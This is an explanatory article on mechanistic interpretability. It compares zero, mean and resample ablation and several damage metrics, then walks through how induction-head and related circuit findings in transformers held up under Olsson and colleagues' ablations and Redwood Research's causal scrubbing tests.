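# Circuit findings that held up when the ablation method and the metric changed: induction heads, modular addition and what they had in common

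## What a circuit claim says and how switching off components tests it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. Many of its findings are about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers. They usually test such a claim by ablation, which means switching the components off and seeing whether the behaviour breaks.

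Researchers can switch off part of a network in more than one way and score the damage in more than one way, and a circuit that passes under one combination can fail under another. Induction heads and the algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition are two of the findings that have held up best under such changes. Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Modular addition is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. What counts as holding up depends on the details of the network and the test.

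### The parts of a transformer

Most of these circuits are in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in some early models. The natural next token after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. Circuit researchers have continued to use the task since then.

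The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on there is one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every later part of the network reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. By the end it is simply a sum:

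final stream = token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

Ablation comes naturally in a transformer because the components' outputs are added together, and researchers can replace one term in the sum. But later components take earlier outputs as input, so changing one term usually changes others too.

An attention head moves information between positions. Its output at position i is

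output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to position j when it works at position i, and W is a fixed matrix. The weights are where the head looks. They come from comparing the contents of the two positions, they add up to 1, and in these models they cover only the current position and earlier ones. The matrix W settles what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK (query-key) and OV (output-value) circuits of the head, and stress that one can study them separately: record the weights in one run, hold them fixed in a second, and all that is left to explain is the copying.

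The Mary sentence shows why the separation matters. Wang and colleagues found a few heads, which they called name movers, that attend from the last position mainly to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. These heads would copy "John" if they attended to it, but a signal that earlier heads wrote into the stream steers them away.

The other kind of component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so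 only the differences between logits matter.

### Circuits, and three ways to switch a component off

A model can be treated as a graph whose components are attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one component reads what another has written. Because all components write to a shared stream, each has an edge to practically every component in later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph whose parts jointly contribute to a behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary task contains 26 attention heads. To run it "alone", they switched off the other heads and left the MLP blocks as they were.

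Switching off always means overwriting, because the components downstream have to read something. Write c(x) for the output of a component c on input x, and M(x; c ← v) for what the model does on x when a researcher replaces that output with the value v. Let D be a chosen set of inputs. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use, the methods are:

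| Method | Ablated model | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x; c ← 0) | Everything the component writes |
| Mean ablation | M(x; c ← average of c(x′) over x′ in D) | Only what varies across D |
| Resample ablation | M(x; c ← c(x′)), with x′ drawn at random from D | Only what varies across D |

Setting a component's output to zero doesn't necessarily switch it off, because later components may rely on its average output as a kind of fixed offset, as Wang and colleagues pointed out. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice, so they used mean ablation instead. For D, they used sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, such as one where Mary and John go to the store and Alice gives the drink. Averaging over these sentences preserves the information that a name belongs in a given slot, but not which name it was. Averaging over the original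 sentences would have kept some of the information they wanted to remove, because one name always occurs twice in those sentences and the average preserves whatever is constant across D.

The case for resampling is that the average of a component's outputs may be something the component never produces on any input, as researchers at Redwood Research noted in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method they proposed in 2022. A resampled output is one the component does produce, but for the wrong input. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm that a replacement can do. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by feeding later components something false, or something that contradicts what the rest of the network has computed. All three methods delete information, and they can also spoof to different degrees. Li and Janson propose searching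 for the constant that hurts the model least, arguing that any damage beyond that minimum must be spoofing.

### A two-head example

Suppose a model has just two heads. Head A outputs +2 when the right answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", and the two answers are equally common. Head B outputs 3 on every input, and a later part of the model works properly only when it receives that 3. Count the right answer's sign as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and let

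score = (A × sign of the right answer) − |B − 3|

The intact model scores 2 on every input.

Ablating Head A lowers the average score from 2 to 0 under all three methods. Zero ablation sets A to 0, so the score is 0. Mean ablation does the same, because A's mean over a balanced set of inputs is also 0. Resample ablation gives A its value from some other input. That value is right half the time, so the score is 2 half the time and −2 otherwise, which averages 0.

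Zero ablation, by contrast, changes head B's value from 3 to 0 and lowers the score by 3 points. B's mean and all its resampled values are 3, so the other two methods leave it unchanged.

| Average cost of ablating | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Head B | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Head B is the most important component in the model under zero ablation, but it does not matter under the other two methods. Both results are correct, because the model needs the 3 that Head B supplies, even though Head B carries no information about the answer. Which head matters more depends on whether supplying a constant counts as part of the job.

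Cases like Head B also occur outside toy arithmetic. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it, so its true circuit was known. The program reports, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which the program needs and which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information but resample ablation preserves it, so the edge counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit and found that they performed poorly, although all three relied on resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the resampling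 circuit instead, and had all three ablate edges, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of D can affect the result as much as the choice of ablation method. If we restrict the example to inputs whose right answer is "yes", Head A's output also becomes constant. Mean and resample ablation over that set then don't reduce performance, even though Head A carries the whole answer.

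Zero ablation can also find less damage than resample ablation, as an example in the *Causal scrubbing* appendix shows. A model computes its answer from two modules, M1 and M2, and a third, M3, becomes active only when M2 outputs zero. Training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network as it learns, could produce such an arrangement. If M2's average output is zero, then zero and mean ablation both set its output to zero, M3 takes over, and M2 looks unnecessary. Resample ablation gives M2 a nonzero but wrong output, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops. When later components make up for part of the damage from an ablation, the effect is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues saw it when they ablated all the name movers together. The model lost only 5% of its preference for the right name, because a set of backup heads had started copying the name.

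### Scoring the damage

The metric measures how much damage the ablation does. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model ranks the right token first. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, averaged over inputs. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". GPT-2 small averages about 3.56 on the sentences of Wang and colleagues. KL divergence compares all the next-token probabilities before ablation (p) with those afterwards (q), as Σ p log(p/q), and is zero only if the two sets are identical.

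*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the weaknesses of each metric. Accuracy registers only changes that cross a threshold. If an answer in the two-head model counts as correct whenever the score is above zero, halving Head A's output would lower the score by a full point but leave accuracy unchanged. Probabilities can distort the size of an effect, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda favor logit difference because components add to the logits more or less directly. But logit difference can improve when an ablation damages both answers, if it lowers the wrong answer's logit more than the right one's. KL divergence detects that damage, but it also picks up many changes unrelated to the behavior being studied.

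Averaging can also hide how an ablation affects individual inputs. Resample ablation of head A causes an average drop of 2, but the drop is 4 on some inputs and zero on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* documents cases where an intervention made a model better on some inputs and worse on others, so the average stayed the same and a false hypothesis passed.

### Necessary, sufficient, and the question of edges

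There are two opposite ways to use an ablation on a proposed circuit S. One can switch S off and see what is lost, or switch off everything else and see what is left. Barez and colleagues turn these into a pair of scores:

necessity = 1 − (metric with S off) / (metric of the intact model)

sufficiency = (metric with everything except S off) / (metric of the intact model)

The circuit consisting of Head A alone has a necessity of 1 under all three methods. Its sufficiency is 1 if Head B is removed by mean or resample ablation, but −0.5 if by zero ablation. So the claim "Head A is the circuit" passes completely or fails badly depending on the ablation method, even with the same model, inputs and metric.

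Heimersheim and Nanda also use "necessary" and "sufficient", but for a somewhat different pair of experiments. A researcher runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then copies component outputs between the runs. Copying corrupted outputs into the clean run shows which components are necessary to maintain the behaviour, while copying clean outputs into the corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two experiments can identify different components. If component C needs the right input from both A and B, corrupting any of the three breaks the behaviour, but restoring only A or only B does not bring it back. If C needs the right input from just one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting only A or only B does no harm. Backup heads are an example of this second case, so a search that removes one component at a time will tend to underrate them and the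 heads they back up.

A circuit can also be sufficient without including every component that contributes to the behavior. The 26 heads of Wang and colleagues recovered 87% of the model's logit difference on their own. Yet a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 points of logit difference out of the original 3.56, so something outside the circuit was contributing. Necessity has to be tested separately, and because deleting enough of any network will hurt it, the test needs a baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compare the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of components of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, since only the excess damage is evidence that the circuit is necessary.

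Any of these methods can be applied to a whole component or a single edge. Ablating a component changes what every later component reads from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them reads. Suppose A and B both affect the output, and B reads from A. A may work entirely through B, or it may act directly while B only boosts or dampens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ablating the direct edge from A to the output can distinguish these cases, but ablating whole components cannot.

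Edge tests and component tests may give different results for the same circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in language models with at least 410 million parameters, circuits kept 35% to 90% accuracy under zero ablation of whole components but at most 0.5% under zero ablation of edges. For the Mary circuit, however, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they ablated edges than when they ablated whole components.

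### Component list, mechanism and scope

"The circuit held up" is therefore ambiguous, and not only because of the ablation method. A circuit finding usually combines different kinds of claims. The component list is the claim about which components matter most, which for the Mary task are the 26 heads. The mechanism is the claim about what those components compute and how they pass information to each other. In the Mary task, they find the name that occurs twice, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. The scope is the claim about which behaviours depend on the mechanism. Wang and colleagues kept this claim close to what they had tested, which was sentences from 15 templates.

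Someone who infers a circuit's mechanism from its heads' usual behaviour can identify the right components and still be wrong about what they do. The Mary circuit includes two induction heads, which Wang and colleagues identified by the standard signs: on repeated random tokens, they look at the token after the earlier occurrence and raise its logit. In the Mary sentences, however, the heads that read from them use their output mainly as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested the induction heads together with another pair of heads that detect duplicates. Altering the position information in the four heads' output did at least 88% of the damage that could be done through the next step of the circuit, while swapping in a different name at the same position did less than 8%.

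More generally, the list of components may not determine the mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several different circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. So agreement on the list does not settle the mechanism. An account can also have the right algorithm but an incomplete list, as with the backup heads, some of which copy names just as the name movers do. Ablating whole components mostly provides evidence about the list, so evidence about the mechanism has to come from finer interventions, on single edges or on one piece of information at a time.

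Scope is the easiest of these claims to leave untested, because an ablation experiment normally measures only the behaviour the researcher set out to explain. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components recurred reliably across examples of a task, and that for most tasks ablating them did more harm than ablating a matched random set. To check scope, they ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. With one of their two circuit-finding methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The gap was 5.4 points with the other method. They used zero ablation, and their conclusions held when they repeated the work with mean ablation.

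## 2021 to 2022: how induction heads were found and first removed

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. In a two-layer model they found induction heads, which continue repeated passages, and worked out from the weights how the heads did this. Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues removed induction heads one at a time from a larger set of models and measured the effect, reporting the results in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

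### From a repeated name to a prediction

If each word is one token, "Curie" is a good guess for the next token in "Marie Curie moved to Paris and Marie", because it followed "Marie" earlier. An induction head makes this prediction using the output of another head in an earlier layer.

The helper is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies the token there into the current position's stream. Once it has run, position 2 holds both its own token, "Curie", and the token before it, "Marie". They don't overwrite each other because the stream has hundreds of dimensions and the head can write in directions that the token vector hardly uses.

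The induction head acts at the last position, where the current token is "Marie". Like any attention head, it computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position it could attend to, and it gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query. Its query represents the current token, and each key represents the token before that key's position, using information from the previous-token head. The best match is therefore position 2, where the previous token is "Marie". The head attends there and copies that position's own token, which raises the logit of "Curie".

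This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to a special marker at the start and adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

One ordinary attention layer cannot do this because, without an earlier head, position 2 contains no information about "Marie" for the query to match. One-layer models copy more crudely. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on fixed statistics about which tokens go together. Elhage and colleagues found that this produces characteristic mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

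### The two weight products and key composition

Each head has four weight matrices. W_Q produces queries, W_K produces keys, W_V picks out what the head takes from a position, and W_O writes it back to the stream. The product W_O W_V is the matrix W in the earlier formula for a head's output. The attention weights in that formula depend on a score for each pair of positions:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

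The head exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials to get the attention weights. The four matrices appear only in the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V, so these two products determine everything the head does.

Elhage and colleagues made the products readable by expressing them in terms of tokens. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. For a head in the first layer, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E gives the score between any two tokens, and W_U W_O W_V W_E gives the effect that attending to any token has on each logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries.

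In the second layer, the keys can also draw on what first-layer heads have written. Write tⱼ for the token at position j, and P for the product W_O W_V of the previous-token head. If we ignore the other heads, the stream at position j after the first layer is roughly

xⱼ ≈ W_E tⱼ + P W_E tⱼ₋₁

Suppose the query depends only on the current token. Then the induction head's score is

score(i, j) ≈ tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) tⱼ + tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P W_E) tⱼ₋₁

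The first term compares the current token with the token at j. The second compares it with the token before j, which is what induction needs. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, or key composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the key. The matrix in the second term has to favour identical tokens, so that the score is high when tⱼ₋₁ and tᵢ are both "Marie". An earlier head can also feed a later head's query (Q-composition) or the content the later head moves (V-composition).

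### Checking the account against the weights

If this account is right, the weights of an induction head should have two properties. The output-value matrix should copy, so that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. The key-composition matrix should match, so that identical tokens get high scores. Elhage and colleagues tested both with eigenvalues. If a matrix M has an eigenvector v with Mv = λv and λ is positive, the combination of tokens v raises its own scores. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, while a copying or matching matrix should have mostly positive ones. They plotted every head by how positive its two sets of eigenvalues were, and all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both were positive.

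They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads by their unusually strong key composition. But strong composition could also have had negative eigenvalues, and it gave no reason to expect the output-value matrices to copy. A more serious limit is that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, so a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of certain tokens when the head attends to them.

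The heads also attended to the right positions when the model was run on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

One of their diagrams later turned out to be wrong because a software bug had distorted the measure of how strongly each pair of heads composed. The corrected diagram left the link to the previous-token head unchanged, so the two-head account was right about the main connection. But the account was incomplete, because the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

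The first ablation, in the same paper, removed classes of paths instead of single heads. Elhage and colleagues ran the model once and recorded all attention patterns. They then ran it again with the patterns fixed and every head's output set to zero, which left only the direct path from the current token to the logits. Further runs restored the paths through one head, and then those through two heads in sequence. Restoring the paths through two heads reduced the loss very little, so V-composition was unimportant in this model. Because the patterns were fixed, the experiment could not measure key composition.

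### A definition that works in larger models

Reading weights in this way becomes much harder once a model has MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Using random tokens rules out heads that simply attend to words that would fit. An induction head must attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

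To measure the first property, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times and put a start marker in front. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the tokens induction would pick. For a token in the second copy, that is the token 24 places back, just after the earlier occurrence. Parts of the paper describe the target as the token before the earlier occurrence, but its examples make clear that it means the one after. The copying score uses the head's direct effect on the logits. It runs from −1, when the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the logit of the token it attends to. They averaged each score over ten random sequences.

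In the small attention-only models, the copying score correlated well with the share of positive eigenvalues in the output-value matrix. The prefix-matching score correlated well with the sum of the eigenvalues of the key-composition matrix, with earlier heads weighted by how closely each one resembled a previous-token head. Tests of behaviour and tests of the weights therefore identified much the same heads in these models.

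Heads that meet the behavioural definition can use different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use a second method. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies that occurrence's position to the current token. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there. In this method, the earlier head's output enters through the induction head's query rather than its key. Both kinds of induction head can score highly on prefix matching, and zeroing out a whole head would not distinguish them. The Anthropic models could not use the second method because they do not add position information to the residual stream.

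Tom Lieberum applied the same definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. In a comment published with the paper, he described a head in the largest GPT-2 model where almost every token in a repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it the first time.

### The change during training

Olsson and colleagues wanted to show that induction heads do more than copy repeated strings. Their hypothesis was that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it with what is now often called the token-loss difference:

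token-loss difference = loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token

They called this the in-context learning score and subtracted in the opposite order, so their values are negative. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The score is different from few-shot accuracy, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly after a few worked examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) measured the two separately.

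The study covered 34 models. Some were small, with one to six layers, and either had MLP blocks or did not. Six "full-scale" models, all with MLP blocks, had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. During training, the researchers saved 200 copies of each small model and 14 or 15 of each full-scale one.

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same short period, between 1 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. In the full-scale models it came roughly 1 to 2% of the way through training. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference stayed low.

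The changes in the models' errors were consistent with induction. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs there. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing alone could mislead, because models may learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The steady value of 0.4 is also hard to interpret. It was nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters, even though the large model predicts far better at every position. Most of the large model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens, so a metric that starts at token 50 captures little of it. Choosing other positions for the comparison made little difference.

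To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture. If induction needs two layers only because a key must contain the previous token, then supplying that token directly should let one layer do the job. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes neighbouring keys:

kⱼ(new) = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

The model learns the number s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. In the example, the key at position 2 can now include "Marie" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this modification went through the phase change, while ordinary one-layer models did not. Two-layer models went through it earlier. This is good evidence about what the mechanism needs, because the researchers changed one thing and the result changed as predicted. It shows that induction is enough to produce the jump in a small model. A large model could still get much of its in-context learning from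 other sources.

### Two ways to knock out a head

The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one head from one saved copy of a small model. Olsson and colleagues describe two ways to remove a head.

A full ablation is a zero ablation of the head. It changes the residual stream that later heads receive as input, so it may also change where they attend.

A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs. The first run leaves the model intact and saves every head's attention pattern. The second replaces the chosen head's output with zeros and forces all heads to use the saved patterns. Later heads lose the content the ablated head would have passed on, but they attend to the same positions as before.

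In an attention-only model, the second method is a plain subtraction. Once the patterns are fixed, each head just multiplies the stream by fixed matrices and adds the result. The logits are then a sum of terms, one for every path from an input token to the output. In a two-layer model,

logits = direct path + single-head paths + paths through two heads

Setting a head's output to zero deletes every term that contains that head and leaves the other terms unchanged, except that layer normalisation rescales the stream before the model computes the logits. The direct path depends only on the current token, so any in-context learning must come from the other terms. In a model with MLP blocks, zeroing a head does more than delete its terms, because the MLPs' nonlinear step makes the effect of one head depend on the other heads' outputs.

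The two methods can disagree sharply about a previous-token head. Suppose that in the Marie example the logit of "Curie" gets 4.0 from the induction head alone, 0.2 from the previous-token head alone and 0.1 from the path through both. These figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the mechanism:

| Fall in the logit of "Curie" | Full ablation | Pattern-preserving ablation |
|---|---|---|
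| Previous-token head | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Induction head | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Under full ablation, the induction head no longer attends to position 2, so its 4.0 disappears as well. Under pattern-preserving ablation, it still attends there because it uses the saved pattern, so the previous-token head looks almost useless, although induction would fail without it. Pattern-preserving ablation therefore measures the content a head moves but not its influence on where other heads attend. Both methods write zeros, so this difference does not depend on switching to a mean or resampled output.

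The paper's main results table uses only pattern-preserving ablation. Olsson and colleagues write that the full-ablation results are in the appendix, but no section there reports them, so readers cannot compare the two methods. The nearest published comparison is in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), where both methods gave similar results in different experiments.

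The missing comparison between the two ablation methods matters less for the central finding, because the induction heads in the attention-only models formed in the last layer. No attention patterns come after that layer, so the two methods have identical effects on those heads. Their effects can differ for previous-token heads and for models with MLP blocks. In models with MLP blocks and five or six layers, the induction heads were more often in the second-to-last layer.

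Olsson and colleagues did not try mean or resample ablation. Zero may be a fairly natural "off" value for an induction head, since the head adds almost nothing when it finds no match. Head B in the earlier toy example would then be different, because the model needed its constant output. But this argument is based on how induction heads behave, and the experiments did not test it.

### What removing the heads did

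Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads without relying on ablation. They used prefix-matching and copying scores, which depend on where a head attends and what it writes, and in the simplest models the weights agreed with those scores. A different ablation method could therefore change the estimate of how much the induction heads matter, but not which heads count as induction heads. Automatic circuit-finding methods, by contrast, often choose components because removing them hurts the model.

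In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads made the difference larger. Olsson and colleagues explain that the model can predict some tokens either from ordinary knowledge of language or from the earlier text. When an ablation damages the model's ability to use that ordinary knowledge, the earlier text improves its predictions by more. A larger difference therefore does not mean that the model has improved.

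"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports a second measure of the ablations, based on the losses on 10,000 tokens. It compares how these losses changed over the phase change with how they changed when a head was removed. Removing induction heads changed them in the opposite direction, as if undoing the phase change. Two metrics therefore supported the same conclusion, although both were applied to the same kind of ablation.

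Two heads were exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head also resembled undoing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP blocks, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others. The researchers could not explain either case.

MLP blocks also make the ablations harder to interpret. Removing a head can shift the input to an MLP block enough to disrupt it, even if the head carried no relevant information, so the ablation exaggerates the head's role. An ablation may also hide a head's role if the MLP block can work with either of two heads, a redundancy like that of the backup heads in the Mary circuit.

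Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly. This is their overall assessment, taking the best argument for each claim:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

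*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) did not ablate the full-scale models, so its grades for large models do not rest on ablation. A bigger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later reported ablations in large models, using few-shot tasks.

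For their own largest model, Olsson and colleagues had examples instead. They found three heads that met the behavioural definition and also did something useful on ordinary or structured text:

| Head in the 13-billion-parameter model | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
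| Matches lines that follow the same pattern | 0.69 | 0.94 |

For the last head, they wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On these problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the right category. This makes it plausible that induction heads match by meaning as well as by exact token. But the results come from three chosen heads, so they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way. The translation head's low copying score also suggests that later layers have to process its output.

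The evidence for the mechanism also came from small models. In another comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described an early test that replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attended to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and letting it also match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The simple account described the previous-token head almost completely, but about a quarter of the induction head's effect depended on attention that the account left out. Redwood's researchers later tested the account by resampling, in *causal scrubbing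 results on induction heads*.

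## 2022 to 2023: resampling tests of how induction heads get their information

Zeroing out a head shows whether a model depends on it, but not where the head gets its information. In the standard account, an induction head's query and values (the content it copies) come directly from the tokens, and its keys come from the previous-token head. Later in 2022, Redwood Research used resampling to test all three claims in a small language model.

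### Resampling everything an explanation leaves out

*Causal scrubbing* treats an explanation as a list of permitted swaps. If a head's query depends only on the current token, everything else that feeds into the query could come from a different text without making the model's predictions worse. The researcher makes every permitted swap in the same run and measures how well the model still predicts. If the explanation omits something the model relies on, the loss goes up.

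The method also allows a finer swap. If a component is supposed to compute whether a number is greater than 3, its output can be replaced with its output on any other input that has the same answer. The induction study relied almost entirely on the simpler swap, which amounts to resample ablation of whatever is irrelevant according to the explanation.

Redwood's researchers rewrote the model so that each later computation that uses a first-layer head's output gets its own copy of that output. They could then change one copy without changing the others. For example, an induction head's keys can receive the previous-token head's real output while its queries receive that head's output on another text. When all the copies come from the same text, the rewritten model makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

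### The heads still matter under resampling

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP blocks. As in the Anthropic models, position information never entered the residual stream. Heads are labeled by layer and then head number, both counted from zero, so 1.5 is head 5 of layer 1. The researchers identified 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and 0.0 as the previous-token head by looking at attention patterns on phrases like "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". None of these choices depended on an ablation.

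The tests measured loss on web text, but only after tokens where a simple induction rule predicts the next token better, on average, than statistics about which tokens usually follow each other. This selection did not depend on whether induction gave the right answer in a particular passage, so a good explanation has to cover the cases where the heads should not copy as well as those where they should.

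The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on this set. Giving both induction heads a different text raised the loss by a third, to 0.213. The increase was large even though resampling, unlike the zero ablation used by Olsson and colleagues, preserves any constant output that the model relies on.

The gap of 0.053 then served as the scale for every explanation:

share of loss recovered = (0.213 − loss after the swaps) / 0.053

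An explanation scores 100% if the model predicts as well as before, and 0% if it predicts no better than when the induction heads receive entirely the wrong text. Scores can fall outside this range, so they aren't true percentages.

### Testing the textbook account part by part

For the queries, the researchers kept the direct contribution of the current token and replaced the layer-0 heads' outputs with those from the other text. This recovered 51% of the loss. The same test on the values recovered 90%.

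The test for the keys was stricter. The keys received only what head 0.0 copies from the previous position. Even 0.0's attention pattern came from the other text, since the pattern of a head that always attends one position back should not depend on what the text is about. This recovered 79%.

When all these swaps were made together, the score fell to 35%, a loss of about 0.194. When only the queries are degraded, the keys and values still receive their normal inputs, and a good key can partly make up for a poor query. In the joint test, no intact input can compensate, and the errors compound because attention depends on the query multiplied by the key, and the head's output depends on the attention multiplied by the value. Multiplying the separate scores gives 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, almost exactly the joint score. This match isn't guaranteed, because attention also involves exponentials,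 but the product is within two percentage points of the joint score for every explanation in the study.

The result did not surprise everyone. Redwood's researchers had described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and asked them to guess the score, and their guesses were roughly right. Elhage and colleagues had also noted that more complex mechanisms were possible.

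### What the first layer contributes

The researchers then loosened the account step by step, and each change that helped showed something about the inputs.

Many layer-0 heads attend substantially to the current position. If a fraction a of such a head's attention goes to its own position, the head adds aWx to the stream there, where x is the token's vector and W is the head's output-value matrix. The stream then contains roughly (I + aW)x instead of x, where I is the identity matrix. This is the same token in a different encoding, and training adapts the induction heads to it. The first refinement supplied this encoding while still taking the layer-0 attention patterns from the other text. It raised the joint score to 62%, and the score for the values alone reached 97%.

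The second refinement let the queries and keys use the last three tokens instead of one. In a passage of the form X A B … X A, the head can then favour an earlier A that also had X before it. This helps with a name like "Dursley", which the model splits into several tokens. The joint score rose to 76%, and three tokens was the shortest window that gave nearly all of the benefit.

Part of the remaining gap came from the test itself. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, every copy of "Democratic" has the same vector, so attending to an earlier copy doesn't change the head's output. But an attention pattern taken from another text marks where that text had matching tokens, so the swap destroys information that the induction head could use under the textbook account. When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head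 untouched, the score reached 91%.

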